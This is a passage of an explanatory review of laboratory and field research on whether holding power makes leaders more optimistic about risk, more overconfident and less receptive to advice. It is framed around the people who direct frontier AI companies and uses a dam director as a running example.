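# How holding power affects leaders' judgment of risk, and what this means for the people who direct frontier AI

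## What power is and how it might change a leader's judgment of risk

Writers on politics have long asked whether power changes the people who hold it, and since the 1970s psychologists have tested this by giving some people control over others and watching what happens. Economists look for the same effects in company records, and political scientists compare office-holders with ordinary citizens. Much of this work concerns risk, particularly whether people with power are too optimistic, too confident, and less likely to listen to warnings.

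The question matters for frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models. Their founders, chief executives and boards decide how fast to train the next one, how long to test it and when to release it. Officials in a few governments decide what the companies may do and how the state will use the technology. Both groups have to judge harms that have little track record and would fall mostly on other people. Outsiders can't easily check their judgment, because the companies hold most of the information.

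### Power, status, authority and the sense of power

In most of this research, power means unequal control over resources or outcomes that other people value, such as money, jobs, physical safety, information and approval. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, defends this definition against an older one, which defines power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance. Tost argues that this ability comes from control over what others value. If you decide who gets something people want, you can make them do things you haven't persuaded them to do.

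Status is the respect a person gets from others. A famous scientist whose warnings many people read has status, while an executive who can cancel the product has power. In Tost's example, an admired team member, Pat, gives a colleague, Sandy, an unwelcome order. Sandy has a reason to obey only if Sandy wants approval from Pat or the team. Authority is power that comes with a role, so a person whose role loses its control over resources keeps the title but not the authority.

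The sense of power is a person's feeling of having influence, which may not match the power they actually hold. Tost cites research on people in powerful positions who feel powerless, and on others who feel powerful by temperament whatever their job. So the head of a company might control billions of dollars and still feel powerless against competitors.

This gap is a problem because many experiments manipulate the feeling of power. In a common method called power priming, researchers make people feel powerful for a short time, usually by asking them to write about an occasion when they had power over someone else. Other experiments give participants a little real control. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, describes one in which researchers told some participants assessing internship applicants that their opinion would count for 30% of the decision. Guinote thinks the various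 methods generally have similar effects. Tost is less sure, and points to an experiment in which giving people control and giving them the feeling of it led to different behaviour.

Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 154 papers to compare felt power (how powerful people feel) with held power (how much power they have). Felt power accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in bold behaviour that the two explained together. After controlling for felt power, holding power was associated with more caution. But the study counted recall exercises and role-plays as felt power and a chief executive's position as held power, so some of the difference may come from comparing laboratory experiments with real workplaces.

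Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, argue that control over resources is only one dimension of power, alongside the ability to set the agenda and to shape what people take for granted. They add that psychologists have mostly studied power through brief exercises with Western undergraduates. Defining power as control over resources is adequate here, since the people who run AI companies plainly control resources that others want, but the reliance on undergraduates is a more serious problem.

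### The parts of a risk judgment

Suppose an engineer tells the director of a dam that the spillway may fail in a heavy flood. The director has to estimate how likely that is (say, 1 in 1,000 in any year) and how bad it would be (say, 200 deaths). She cares to some degree about the people downstream, who are not her neighbours, and has some degree of confidence in her estimate of the likelihood. When the engineer later puts the likelihood at 1 in 100, she may or may not revise her estimate toward his. If the engineer is right, the expected toll is two deaths every year, rather than the one death every five years that her estimate implies.

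Power could change a leader's estimate of how likely harm is, their estimate of how bad it would be, their concern for the people who would bear it, their confidence in their estimates, or their openness to correction. An observer who sees only that the director kept the dam running can't tell which of these went wrong, or whether any did. She may have underestimated the odds, or judged them correctly and cared too little about the village. A taste for gambling is a separate factor, since a person can see a danger accurately and still accept it because the gain appeals to them.

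Overconfidence, being surer of one's judgment, ability or control than the facts warrant, also needs to be broken down. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that researchers had used the word for three different things. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, control or chance of success, like a student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above others, like a student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty. Researchers measure it by asking, for example, for a range that the person is 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

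People do not show all three together. On hard tasks they tend to overestimate their own score but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they tend to do the reverse. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a quiz-taker expected everyone to score about 5 out of 10, but the quiz is so hard that everyone gets 2. She senses that it went badly and guesses 3 for herself. She knows less about how the others did, so she guesses 4 for them. Both guesses are reasonable given what she knows, but she has overestimated her score and underplaced herself.

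Each form of overconfidence would harm a leader's judgment in a different way. Overestimating her control lowers her estimate of the chance of an accident. Overprecision makes a wrong estimate harder to correct, and Moore and Healy found it the most persistent of the three. Overplacement matters when she reasons that dangerous work is safer in her hands than in a rival's. Evidence of one form in leaders is not evidence of the others.

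### Theories of what power does to judgment

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published the most influential theory, approach-inhibition theory, in 2003. It holds that people with power have more rewards within reach and fewer people who can punish or obstruct them. These conditions activate what the psychologist Jeffrey Gray called the behavioural approach system, which steers a person toward rewards. People in this state feel good, notice opportunities, think quickly and by habit, and hold back less. People without power face threats and constraints, which activate a separate inhibition system that makes them stop and become watchful.

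If that is right, the dam's director would notice the revenue before she noticed the crack. She would gradually lower her estimates of how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do, and her quick thinking would leave little room for doubt. But Keltner and colleagues expected power to lower people's inhibitions less when the hierarchy is unstable, or when the powerful are accountable, meaning that they have to justify their decisions to someone who can reward or punish them.

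Tyler Sabey, a management researcher, led a pooled test of more than 400 studies and found that power raises attention to rewards more than it lowers attention to threats, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). A leader might therefore see a danger about as clearly as anyone else and still go ahead because the reward looks bigger.

Magee and Smith, in *The social distance theory of power* (2013), doubt both how much approach-inhibition theory can predict and how directly the evidence supports its mechanism. In their account, a boss needs less from a subordinate than the subordinate needs from the boss, so the boss has less reason to seek closeness and feels more distant. This distance makes other people's thoughts and feelings harder to make out and gives their opinions less weight. It also leads the boss to think more abstractly, with less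 attention to detail, and Magee and Smith link abstract thinking to greater certainty.

On this account, the director's first estimate could be perfectly good, but power weakens her concern for the village and her willingness to hear the engineer out. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* (Kim and May, 2025) complicates this by separating the feeling of controlling others from the feeling of being free of their influence. People who felt in control of others were less inclined to ask for advice, but people who felt free of others' influence were more inclined to. If independence by itself made people less willing to listen, both groups should have been less inclined to ask. A defender of the theory can reply that unequal dependence between two people is what matters, and that this is closer to control than to freedom.

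Pike and Galinsky (2020) offer a third account, in which power leads people to act by weakening what holds them back, whereas earlier theorists thought it strengthened the drive to act. On this account, powerful people think failure is less likely, would be hurt less by it, pay less attention to other people's feelings, and are less distracted from their goals. This is the most worrying of the theories for risk judgment, because it implies that power affects the perceived probability of failure, the harm failure would do to the leader, and the leader's concern for others. It is also hard to tell apart from approach-inhibition theory. "Failure is unlikely" and "success is likely" are the same estimate, so a researcher who asks only about the odds can't tell whether power has weakened restraint or strengthened drive. Varying the size of the gain and the size of the loss separately would be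 more informative.

Bold action is also weak evidence that power changes a leader's judgment of risk. In an experiment in *From power to action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003), people primed with power were more likely to do something about an annoying fan in the room. This shows a greater readiness to act, but not that anyone misjudged a risk.

Not everyone expects power to make judgment worse. *Drunk, Powerful, and in the Dark* (Hirsh, Galinsky and Zhong, 2011) argues that power, like alcohol and anonymity, weakens the competing impulses that normally hold people back, so people act on their strongest impulse, whether it is generous or selfish. Guinote argues that power makes people pursue their main goal with more energy and focus. A director whose main goal is that no dam of hers ever fails might then look harder for cracks than a powerless person would, and miss other things.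 Tost goes further and argues that people who feel powerful in a real job often feel responsible too, and pay more attention to those who depend on them. Tost suspects that the usual experiments hide this because a ten-minute exercise with strangers gives participants nobody to be responsible for.

### Change, selection and situation

Suppose a survey finds that heads of companies see less danger in a new technology than their employees do. Power may have changed how they judge risk. The difference could also be a selection effect, if confident people rise to the top more often and the leaders thought this way before they had power. Or the job may explain it, because leaders see figures that others don't, hear softened versions of bad news, and often gain more from a success than they lose from a failure. An ordinary person with the same briefings and pay might give the same answer on her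 first day in the job. And if the leaders' private figures are good, their lower estimate of the danger may be correct.

Selection alone can make overconfidence much more common among leaders than among candidates, even if power changes nobody. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are overconfident, and that overconfident candidates have a 15% chance of becoming leaders, while the rest have a 5% chance. Then 3 of the 20 overconfident candidates become leaders, along with 4 of the other 80. About 43% of the leaders are overconfident, compared with 20% of the candidates.

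Careers usually involve more than one promotion. If the seven faced another round in which overconfident people had the same threefold advantage, we would expect about 69% of the winners to be overconfident, and about 87% after a third round. The real advantage is probably smaller and less steady, but even a small bias in promotions can add up over a career to a large difference in who reaches the top.

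These explanations can all be true at once. In the psychologist Susan Fiske's 1993 model, as Guinote describes it, power holders pay less attention to others for any of three reasons: they have too many other things to deal with, they don't depend on the people below them, or they have dominant personalities and don't care to pay attention. These reasons correspond roughly to situation, change and selection. Sabey combines change and selection. He holds that power magnifies traits people already have, which makes the choice of leader matter more.

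The right remedy depends on the main reason powerful people judge risk differently. If power changes people, limiting how long they hold it could help. If overconfident people are more likely to be selected, term limits would only replace one with another, and the appointment process needs fixing. If the job itself is the cause, pay and the flow of information need to change. Researchers can rule out selection in the laboratory by assigning power at random. Chief executives and presidents aren't chosen at random, so the best evidence about them comes from measuring the same people before and after they take office.

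### Effect sizes and control groups

Psychologists usually report the size of a difference as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Suppose people who feel powerful put a project's chance of success at an average of 62%, others put it at 58%, and the standard deviation is 20 points. Then d is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen powerful person will be more optimistic than a randomly chosen other person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. At a d of 0.5 the figure is about 64%, so an effect can be real and still be of very little use in predicting how any particular leader will judge a risk.

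The comparison group also matters. A control group gets neither power nor powerlessness, and so shows how people answer without any intervention. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies of power and found that 64.4% compared only powerful people with powerless ones, while just 17% included both groups and a control. Without a control, a gap between the two groups might come entirely from the powerless becoming gloomier. Yet in more than half of the studies without a control, the researchers credited the result to high power. A new chief executive has usually come from another senior job, so the relevant comparison for her is between high power and an ordinary amount of it.

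## Laboratory experiments on optimism, risk-taking and overconfidence

To study how power affects judgment, researchers can prime a sense of power with a writing task, put people in the role of boss or subordinate, or use questionnaires to measure how powerful people already feel. The first two methods let researchers assign power at random, while questionnaires measure feelings that come from people's own lives.

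### How experimenters create or measure power

The usual written-recall task comes from the 2003 paper *From power to action*. Sixty-six undergraduates described either an incident in which they had power over someone or one in which someone had power over them. Power meant being able to evaluate the other person or control whether that person got something they wanted. Each student then went alone to a room where a fan blew straight at the chair. There, the students who had recalled having power divided lottery tickets for a $300 dinner between themselves and another participant, while the others could only predict how someone else would divide them. Of the students who had recalled having power, 69% moved the fan or switched it off, compared with 42% of the others.

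In another experiment in the same paper, which assigned people roles, 32 students and university staff filled in a questionnaire about their grades, leadership experience and personality. The experimenter took the answers out of the room, marked them with a red pen, and came back to announce who would be the manager. The researchers had actually assigned the roles at random before anyone arrived. The manager went to another room, received a bag of Lego, and was told that the questionnaire had shown them to be the best person for the role. The manager would direct the others in building a model, evaluate them in private, and decide how to split a $15 bonus, and the builders would have no chance to evaluate the manager.

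Before the building task, everyone played one hand of blackjack on a computer, which the experimenter described as a pretest for another study. In blackjack, the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The player held 16, the dealer showed a 10, and the only decision was whether to take another card. Twelve of the 13 managers took one, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates and 10 of the 17 people with no assigned role. The experimenter then said that time had run out, and the building task never took place.

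Taking a card in that position improves the odds, although more than two-thirds of professional players don't do it. So the managers were bolder than the others and also played better. But the numbers are small. If one more manager had declined the card, chance alone would have produced a gap as large as the remaining one between managers and subordinates about one time in nine. The managers had also just heard that they were the best person to lead, and this praise could have raised their confidence even without the control they were given.

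Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska (2022), in *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking*, measured how powerful people already felt. In their first study, conducted online, 328 Polish working adults looked at a chart of a share's price over 12 months and split 10,000 zlotys (about $2,400) of pretend money between the share and a bank account that paid no interest. They repeated this with a second chart, and also made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The results earned them points that they could exchange for prizes. They rated how risky the choices had seemed, from 0 to 100, and finally rated their agreement with eight statements about their power, such as that they can get others to do what they want.

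People who felt more powerful put more money into the shares and saw less risk in them, but the correlations were only about 0.2, so felt power accounted for about 4% of the variation in each. Participants were not randomly assigned to feel powerful, so bold people may come to feel powerful. They also answered the questions about power last, so their earlier choices could have influenced their answers.

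### Optimism about danger

In 2006, Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky published five studies, all using students, on whether power makes people more optimistic about risk. In the first, according to a university release on Newswise, students who generally felt powerful were more optimistic about their own futures, including their chances of enjoying their jobs after graduation, avoiding gum disease and avoiding turbulence on flights. The turbulence result is the most telling because students who feel powerful may really have better job prospects, but passengers have no control over turbulence.

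In the second study, students induced to feel powerful gave more optimistic estimates of dangers in the world at large, such as floods, fires and heart disease, than students induced to feel powerless. Some of that gap could come from pessimism among the powerless students. In the third study, the researchers primed students with the idea of power without their noticing, then offered them several plans for a car manufacturer that had to close plants and lay people off. Powerful students chose the riskier plan more often than both powerless and neutral students. Describing the outcomes as gains or as losses also changed students' choices, but this effect was separate from the effect of power.

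The last two studies looked at intended and actual behaviour. In the first, students read a scenario and said how likely they would be to have sex without a condom. Those who felt powerful saw less danger in it and were more willing. In the second, pairs of students played a job candidate and a recruiter in a negotiation. The more powerful a student felt, the more they revealed about what they wanted. This is risky because the other side can exploit the information, but it also helps the two find a deal that suits both.

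Anderson and Galinsky also tested two possible links between power and these choices: how dangerous people thought the act was, and how much faith they had in their own abilities. Perceived danger explained the effect of power, though only partly in the negotiation, and faith in one's abilities did not. This suggests that power lowers a person's estimate of how likely harm is, which was the first part of the dam director's judgment. But the researchers did not randomly assign perceptions of danger, so a student who had already decided to take the risk could have played down the danger to justify the decision.

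The effect was weaker when the powerful person felt responsible, which fits Tost's suspicion about brief exercises with strangers. But feeling responsible is different from being accountable. The dam's director may feel responsible for the village even if nobody there can dismiss her, and she may have to answer to a board without feeling responsible for the village. Anderson and Galinsky's result is about the feeling, and an institution can't simply order its leaders to feel responsible.

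### Illusory control and losing bets

In 2009 Nathanael Fast, Gruenfeld, Niro Sivanathan and Galinsky published experiments on the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence things that are beyond one's control. In one, participants predicted how a die would land and chose whether to roll it themselves or let someone else do it. The chance of a correct prediction is one in six whoever rolls. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008) reported that everyone in the powerful group chose to roll, compared with 58% of the powerless.

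The finding is easy to overstate. Participants gave up nothing by rolling the die themselves, so someone who simply enjoys rolling dice would make the same choice as someone who believes that their hand affects the number. Most of the powerless participants also chose to roll. A dam's director who overrates her control over a flood makes a much more serious mistake, and the experiment doesn't show whether power would lead her to make it.

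Fast and colleagues published experiments on overconfident decisions in 2012. According to *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), a release from the USC Marshall School of Business, participants first wrote about having or lacking power. They then answered six factual questions, stated how well they thought they had done, and bet money on it. The participants who felt powerful lost money, while the others bet more cautiously and did not. Fast described the result as overprecision, but a bet on one's own score can also reflect overestimation, and the two are hard to separate here.

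Of the five experiments, three used written recall, one measured the power people had at work, and one assigned high-power and low-power roles. In the third experiment, the sense of power, not a good mood, accounted for the overconfidence. In the fourth, people with power at work were overconfident only when that power was on their minds.

In the fifth experiment, participants answered yes-or-no questions that supposedly measured their aptitude for leadership, and a computer gave them random scores from "poor" to "excellent". Those with low scores read that they might be less competent than others. Everyone then bet on how well they would do on six trivia questions. People in powerful roles again lost more money, except for those who had received a low score. So holding a powerful role made people overconfident only if they also felt competent.

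This seems to contradict Anderson and Galinsky, who found that faith in one's own abilities did not explain the effect of power on risk. But the two tasks were different, since a person's ability strongly affects a trivia score and has little to do with whether there will be a flood. Power may make people more hopeful about the world and more certain of their own knowledge through separate mechanisms, so a remedy for one might not affect the other. Telling the dam's director that she knows less about concrete than she thinks could make her less sure of her own opinion without changing her hunch that heavy floods are rare.

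### When power is insecure

In two other papers, power sometimes made people more careful. In 2007 Jon Maner and colleagues reported two experiments that took account of how much each participant wanted power. Giving people a powerful position increased risk-taking among those who cared little about power and reduced it among those who cared a lot. In the second experiment, the people who wanted power were more cautious only when the hierarchy was unstable, so that they could lose their position. When their position was secure, they took more risk, and so did the people who didn't much want power.

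Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011), in *Something to lose and nothing to gain*, reported four studies that varied whether the participants' position was secure. Powerful people took more risk when their position was insecure. Among people without power, those who were stuck at the bottom took more risk than those who might move up. Jordan (2012), in *Power and Risk*, lists the kinds of risk involved: plans for an organisation, play at blackjack, and choices with the participants' own money at stake.

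Jordan attributes the pattern to stress. The idea came from Robert Sapolsky's research on other primates, which found that dominant animals take fewer risks than subordinates in a stable hierarchy but more when the hierarchy is unstable. Those with the most to defend, or the least prospect of improvement, are under the most stress. In the experiments, insecure managers and permanently powerless subordinates had faster heart rates than the other participants. People also took more risk when the researchers raised their stress directly.

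Maner's and Jordan's teams both found that the security of power affects risk-taking, but in opposite directions. In Maner's second experiment, insecure power made people who wanted power more cautious, and secure power made everyone bolder. In Jordan's experiments, people with insecure power took more risk than people with secure power. Keltner and colleagues had expected power to loosen inhibitions less in an unstable hierarchy, which fits Maner's result but not Jordan's.

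Maner's participants may have been cautious because they could lose their power through the choices they were making. Jordan's explanation doesn't require the gamble to affect the person's position. People under strain might become careful about whatever could get them dismissed and reckless about everything else. That would fit both sets of results, but it is a guess. The answer matters for real leaders because few of them have secure power. Boards dismiss chief executives, voters remove governments, and companies lose their lead to rivals.

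### Riskier choices with the same view of the risk

Sekścińska and colleagues also ran an experiment with a control group, which Schaerer and colleagues had found most research on power lacked. The 388 participants were again working adults. The powerful group read and judged three sentences that another person had written for a creative task, and decided whether the writer deserved extra points. The powerless group expected to write sentences of their own and have someone judge them. The control group read the same material and did the task without a judge. Everyone then made the same investment and lottery choices as in the earlier study.

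| Average result | Powerful | Control | Powerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money put into shares, first decision | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| Money put into shares, second decision | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| Riskier lotteries chosen, out of 10 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Optimism at that moment, 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Perceived risk of the first share, 0 to 100 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Perceived risk of the lotteries, 0 to 100 | 72 | 67 | 71 |

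Measured against the control group, the effect of power was about 0.34 standard deviations on the first investment and 0.57 on the lotteries. On investments, the powerless group was about as far below the control group as the powerful group was above it, so an experiment without a control group would have made the effect of power look about twice as large.

Power made people more optimistic in general and more willing to take risks, but the differences in how risky they thought the choices were are small enough to be due to chance. This conflicts with Anderson and Galinsky's finding that power increased risk-taking by making choices seem less dangerous. It fits better with Sabey's pooled result, in which power mainly raised attention to rewards. The difference matters for safeguards because better forecasts could help leaders who underestimate danger, but a leader who has already read the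 forecast correctly and is going ahead anyway won't learn anything from them.

Sekścińska and colleagues dropped 17 people from this experiment for making senseless choices in the lotteries, such as refusing the larger of two certain prizes. Fifteen of the 17 came from the powerful group, which partly undoes the random assignment. The exclusions can't explain the whole result, because even if all 15 had put nothing into the first share, the powerful group would still have invested about 53% on average. The tiny stakes are another reason for caution. Keeping all the money in the bank earned four points, and investing earned between one and seven.

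In a larger experiment, Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) found almost no effect of power on risk-taking. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* describes how they recruited more than 1,600 people online. Some did the written-recall task, which critics consider unreliable because participants can often guess what the researcher expects. Others joined groups of seven, in which one person had real control over how to distribute five lottery tickets among five others, while the seventh only watched. Everyone then took three tests of risk-taking: they rated their own willingness to take risks, pumped up a digital balloon that earned more money with each pump until it burst, and chose between a certain sum and an even chance of winning $7.

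People given power rated themselves slightly more willing to take risks, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Power had no detectable effect on their choices in the balloon task or the gamble, which affected their pay. In a pretest, people who gave out tickets felt far more powerful than those who watched, as intended. Feeling much more powerful therefore doesn't necessarily make people gamble more.

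The 2021 and 2022 experiments may have had different results because judging another person's work is a richer kind of power than handing out tickets, or because the tasks or participants differed. Khademi and colleagues tested about four times as many people, so their result is stronger evidence about the average effect, which is probably small for choices that involve money. Their result also casts doubt on experiments that only asked people what they would do, like the condom scenario.

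### Confidence and the illusion of understanding

Most people believe they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and it is a hazard for leaders who make decisions about technology they didn't build. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) ran three studies with 607 people in total to test whether power makes the illusion worse.

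In the first experiment, 163 people, nearly all of them students, imagined either choosing a new flatmate from several applicants or urgently needing a room in an unattractive flat. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood various things, explained three of them in writing, and rated their understanding again. Some explained devices, such as a sewing machine, and others explained procedures, such as cooking pasta. Five trained judges rated the explanations on the same scale.

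For procedures, powerful participants rated their understanding at 4.43, and the judges gave them 3.88. Powerless participants rated themselves at 4.24 and received 4.20 from the judges. Körner and colleagues treat this gap between self-rating and performance as general overconfidence, and only the powerful group showed it clearly. The powerful rated themselves only slightly higher than the powerless did, and most of the difference came from the judges' lower ratings of their explanations. Power may have made powerful participants put in less effort without lowering their opinion of the result. Körner and colleagues had not planned the comparison with the judges' ratings in advance, so it needs to be replicated.

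Power slightly strengthened people's illusion of understanding devices in the first study, but the effect disappeared in the next two. In the second study, 202 people imagined either selecting staff for a student consultancy or badly needing a job there. The role strongly affected how powerful they felt, but not how much they overrated their understanding of zippers and toilets. Körner and colleagues suggest that the vouchers they offered for good performance may have made powerful people more careful. In the third study, they removed that incentive and measured how powerful 242 people, with an average age of 45, generally felt. Participants' sense of power had almost no correlation with the illusion.

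These results also fit poorly with the link that Magee and Smith draw between power, abstract thinking and certainty. In the second study, power had no effect on how abstractly people thought. In the third, people who felt more powerful thought slightly more abstractly, but this was unrelated to the illusion. So a leader who overestimates her understanding of a technology may simply be making a common human mistake.

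### From minutes of power to years in office

Experimenters assigned power at random in most of these studies, so the results are evidence that feeling powerful can itself change behaviour, at least in some people and on some tasks. They are much weaker evidence of how much a leader's behaviour would change. According to the Newswise release, Anderson and Galinsky's findings apply to heads of state and chief executives, but the studies it describes involved only students.

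Jordan argues that effects which appear within fifteen minutes in a laboratory should be larger in jobs that constantly remind people of their power. That is plausible if the effects build up, but people also get used to power, and a director in her tenth year may no longer feel any rush when she signs an order. Fast and colleagues' experiment on power at work gives some support to both views, since people with real power were overconfident only when they had it in mind. A leader's judgment might therefore vary from day to day, and be worse after an ovation than after an afternoon spent on budget tables.

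In the betting and investment tasks, people risked small sums or points and bore the losses themselves, whereas the dam's director risks other people's lives and may keep her job and her house if the dam fails. We can therefore learn something about optimism and confidence from these tasks, but hardly anything about concern for the people who would bear the harm. The participants also decided alone, within minutes, while a director has time to check records and consult engineers, which could correct her first impression if she listens. Fast advises leaders to surround themselves with people who will criticise their ideas, although greater confidence probably makes that advice harder to follow.

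Using working adults, as Sekścińska and colleagues did, addresses part of the complaint about students, but not the problem raised by Maner's first experiment. In that experiment, power made people who had little desire for it bolder and people who wanted it more careful. Most heads of companies and governments have spent years trying to get power. Assigning power at random removes the selection effect, but it also means that the average participant would probably never have sought the job.

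## Laboratory experiments on perspective-taking and advice

An overconfident leader can still decide well if other people correct her. She first has to realise that they know something she doesn't, and then change her estimate. The first step takes perspective-taking, which means working out what another person sees, knows or feels. Psychologists have tested whether power interferes with either step. One of their best-known results on perspective-taking disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiment with about 70 times as many people. The results on advice are more consistent, although the effect may be small.

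### The forehead, the restaurant and the faces

*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld, 2006) reported four experiments and a correlational study. In one experiment, people primed with high or low power drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those primed with high power were more likely to draw it as if reading it themselves, so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them. Galinsky and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that power makes people less inclined to adopt another person's viewpoint unprompted.

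Two more experiments were about privileged knowledge, meaning things that one person knows and others don't. In the first, 42 undergraduates did the written-recall task, then imagined going with a colleague to a fancy restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended, and having a poor time. The colleague emails the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The student knows this is sarcasm, but the friend, who wasn't there, has no way to tell.

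The students rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. Those who had written about having power gave an average of 3.74, and those who had written about lacking it gave 4.84. The first group seemed to forget that the friend didn't know what they knew. A dam's director could make the same mistake if she has read the flood tables, assumes the villagers downstream know what is in them, and takes their silence for consent.

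In the last experiment, people primed with high power were worse than a control group at recognising emotions from other people's expressions. In the correlational study, which used questionnaires, people who scored higher on power scored lower on perspective-taking.

The restaurant experiment found a large effect (d = 0.77), but with only 42 participants, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12, a negligible effect, to 1.41, a very large one. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 21 people in each group, a difference must be about 0.62 or more to be statistically significant. If the true effect had been 0.2, the experiment would probably not have detected it, and if it had, the estimate would have been at least three times too large.

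### Repeating the experiments

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people from 20 groups of students in the United States and Canada and an online sample. They mainly wanted to know whether psychological results change over a semester, so they tested ten known effects with the same procedure in every sample. They consulted the original researchers on the design and thank Galinsky and Inesi for their advice.

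This time the students who had written about power rated the message's sincerity at 3.75, and the others rated it at 3.80, a difference of d = 0.03 (95% interval -0.04 to 0.10). If the 2006 estimate were right, a random high-power person would do worse on this task than a random low-power person about 71% of the time. On the new estimate, the figure is about 51%, and even at the top of the interval it is only about 53%. The length of people's essays made no difference. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the participants showed a strong Stroop effect in the same sessions (people are slower to identify the colour of a word's letters when the word names a different colour).

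The high-power average was almost the same in both experiments, but the low-power average fell from 4.84 to 3.80. The original gap therefore came from a few low-power students who gave the message unusually high marks, which nobody could see without a control group. Powerlessness may have made those students more considerate, but chance is the simpler explanation.

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk repeated the forehead experiment in person, and online with American and British participants, and reported the results in a 2017 conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. Only the online Americans leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean that power made no difference. This rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one, in either direction.

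Neither team repeated the other experiment on privileged knowledge, the test of reading emotions or the correlational study. FORRT, a group that promotes open research, keeps a public list of replications, and its entry for the paper, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, records only the *Many Labs 3* attempt. Strictly speaking, the emotion result still stands, but it deserves less trust now that the restaurant result, from the same team and paper, has not held up.

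### Whether the memory comes easily

Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and a colleague (2017) offer a reason why such experiments might fail. They argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that writing about a time when one had power works only if the memory comes easily. Someone who struggles to think of such a time may conclude that she doesn't usually have much power.

Lammers and colleagues asked 202 Americans online to write down either two or eight memories of having power or of lacking it. After two memories, people who wrote about having power rated their confidence at 5.26 out of 7 on average, and people who wrote about lacking it rated theirs at 4.09. After eight, which most people found harder, the averages were 4.76 and 4.62, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers say this answers critics who think participants guess the purpose of the task and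 play along, because the people who wrote eight memories had the best chance of guessing but showed the weakest effect.

In three smaller experiments of 97 to 146 people each, the researchers asked participants how easily the memory had come to mind. When the memory came easily, recalling power made people more confident, slower to obey a landlord who wanted them to move out, and more tolerant of speeding to reach an appointment. When the memory did not come easily, these effects disappeared, and the last two showed hints of reversing.

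None of the four experiments measured perspective-taking, so the difficulty of recalling power is only a possible explanation for the failed replication. People in the three smaller experiments mostly found the task easy, with averages above 5 on a seven-point scale. Difficulty could explain a result of almost exactly zero only if thousands of students found the task unusually hard, or if opposite effects in different students cancelled out. Lammers and colleagues suggest that students might struggle to recall power during final exams, but Ebersole and colleagues collected data from August to December and saw little sign that their results changed over the semester.

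If memories that come easily make the effect stronger, it should be strongest in leaders who have real power every day and never have to search for an example. Researchers could test this by giving the restaurant task to executives and to people in ordinary jobs, though selection would again complicate the comparison.

### Brain responses and accurate readers

Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014) looked for the effect in the brain. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, participants did the same writing task, with a control group that wrote about the previous day. They then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers used magnetic pulses to measure how strongly the participants' motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, responded. Psychologists call this response motor resonance, and some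 think it helps people understand one another.

Motor resonance in response to a hand squeezing a ball was lower in the high-power group than in the low-power group. But the researchers didn't test whether anyone misread another person, so the result doesn't show that a powerful person would fail to understand a frightened engineer. The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014), a student newspaper report, notes that scientists recommended repeating the study with more participants. It also reports Inzlicht's view that everyone has the capacity for empathy and that using it depends on motivation. If so, a leader who misreads people may be able to read them well when she has a reason to.

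Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park reported in 2001 that people in powerful roles could be better than their subordinates at telling apart the people they dealt with. In 2009 Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall reported that people given power judged others' thoughts and feelings more accurately than people without it. Guinote's account of power as focus can explain both these results and the 2006 ones, since a manager will study her staff if her goal depends on understanding them and ignore them otherwise. An account this flexible is hard to refute unless researchers establish people's goals beforehand.

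So the laboratory evidence that power makes people bad at understanding others is weak. A few minutes of feeling powerful probably doesn't make much difference on average, but that doesn't mean powerful people understand others well.

### How far advice moves an estimate

Experiments on advice use a more exact measure. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the two estimates that the participant moves:

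weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the leader ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. Suppose she puts the risk of a serious accident at 2% and an adviser puts it at 20%. With a weight of 0.3, she moves 5.4 of the 18 points between the two estimates and ends at 7.4%. With a weight of 0.1, she moves 1.8 points and ends at 3.8%. If she would stop the project at a risk of 5%, she stops it in the first case and continues in the second.

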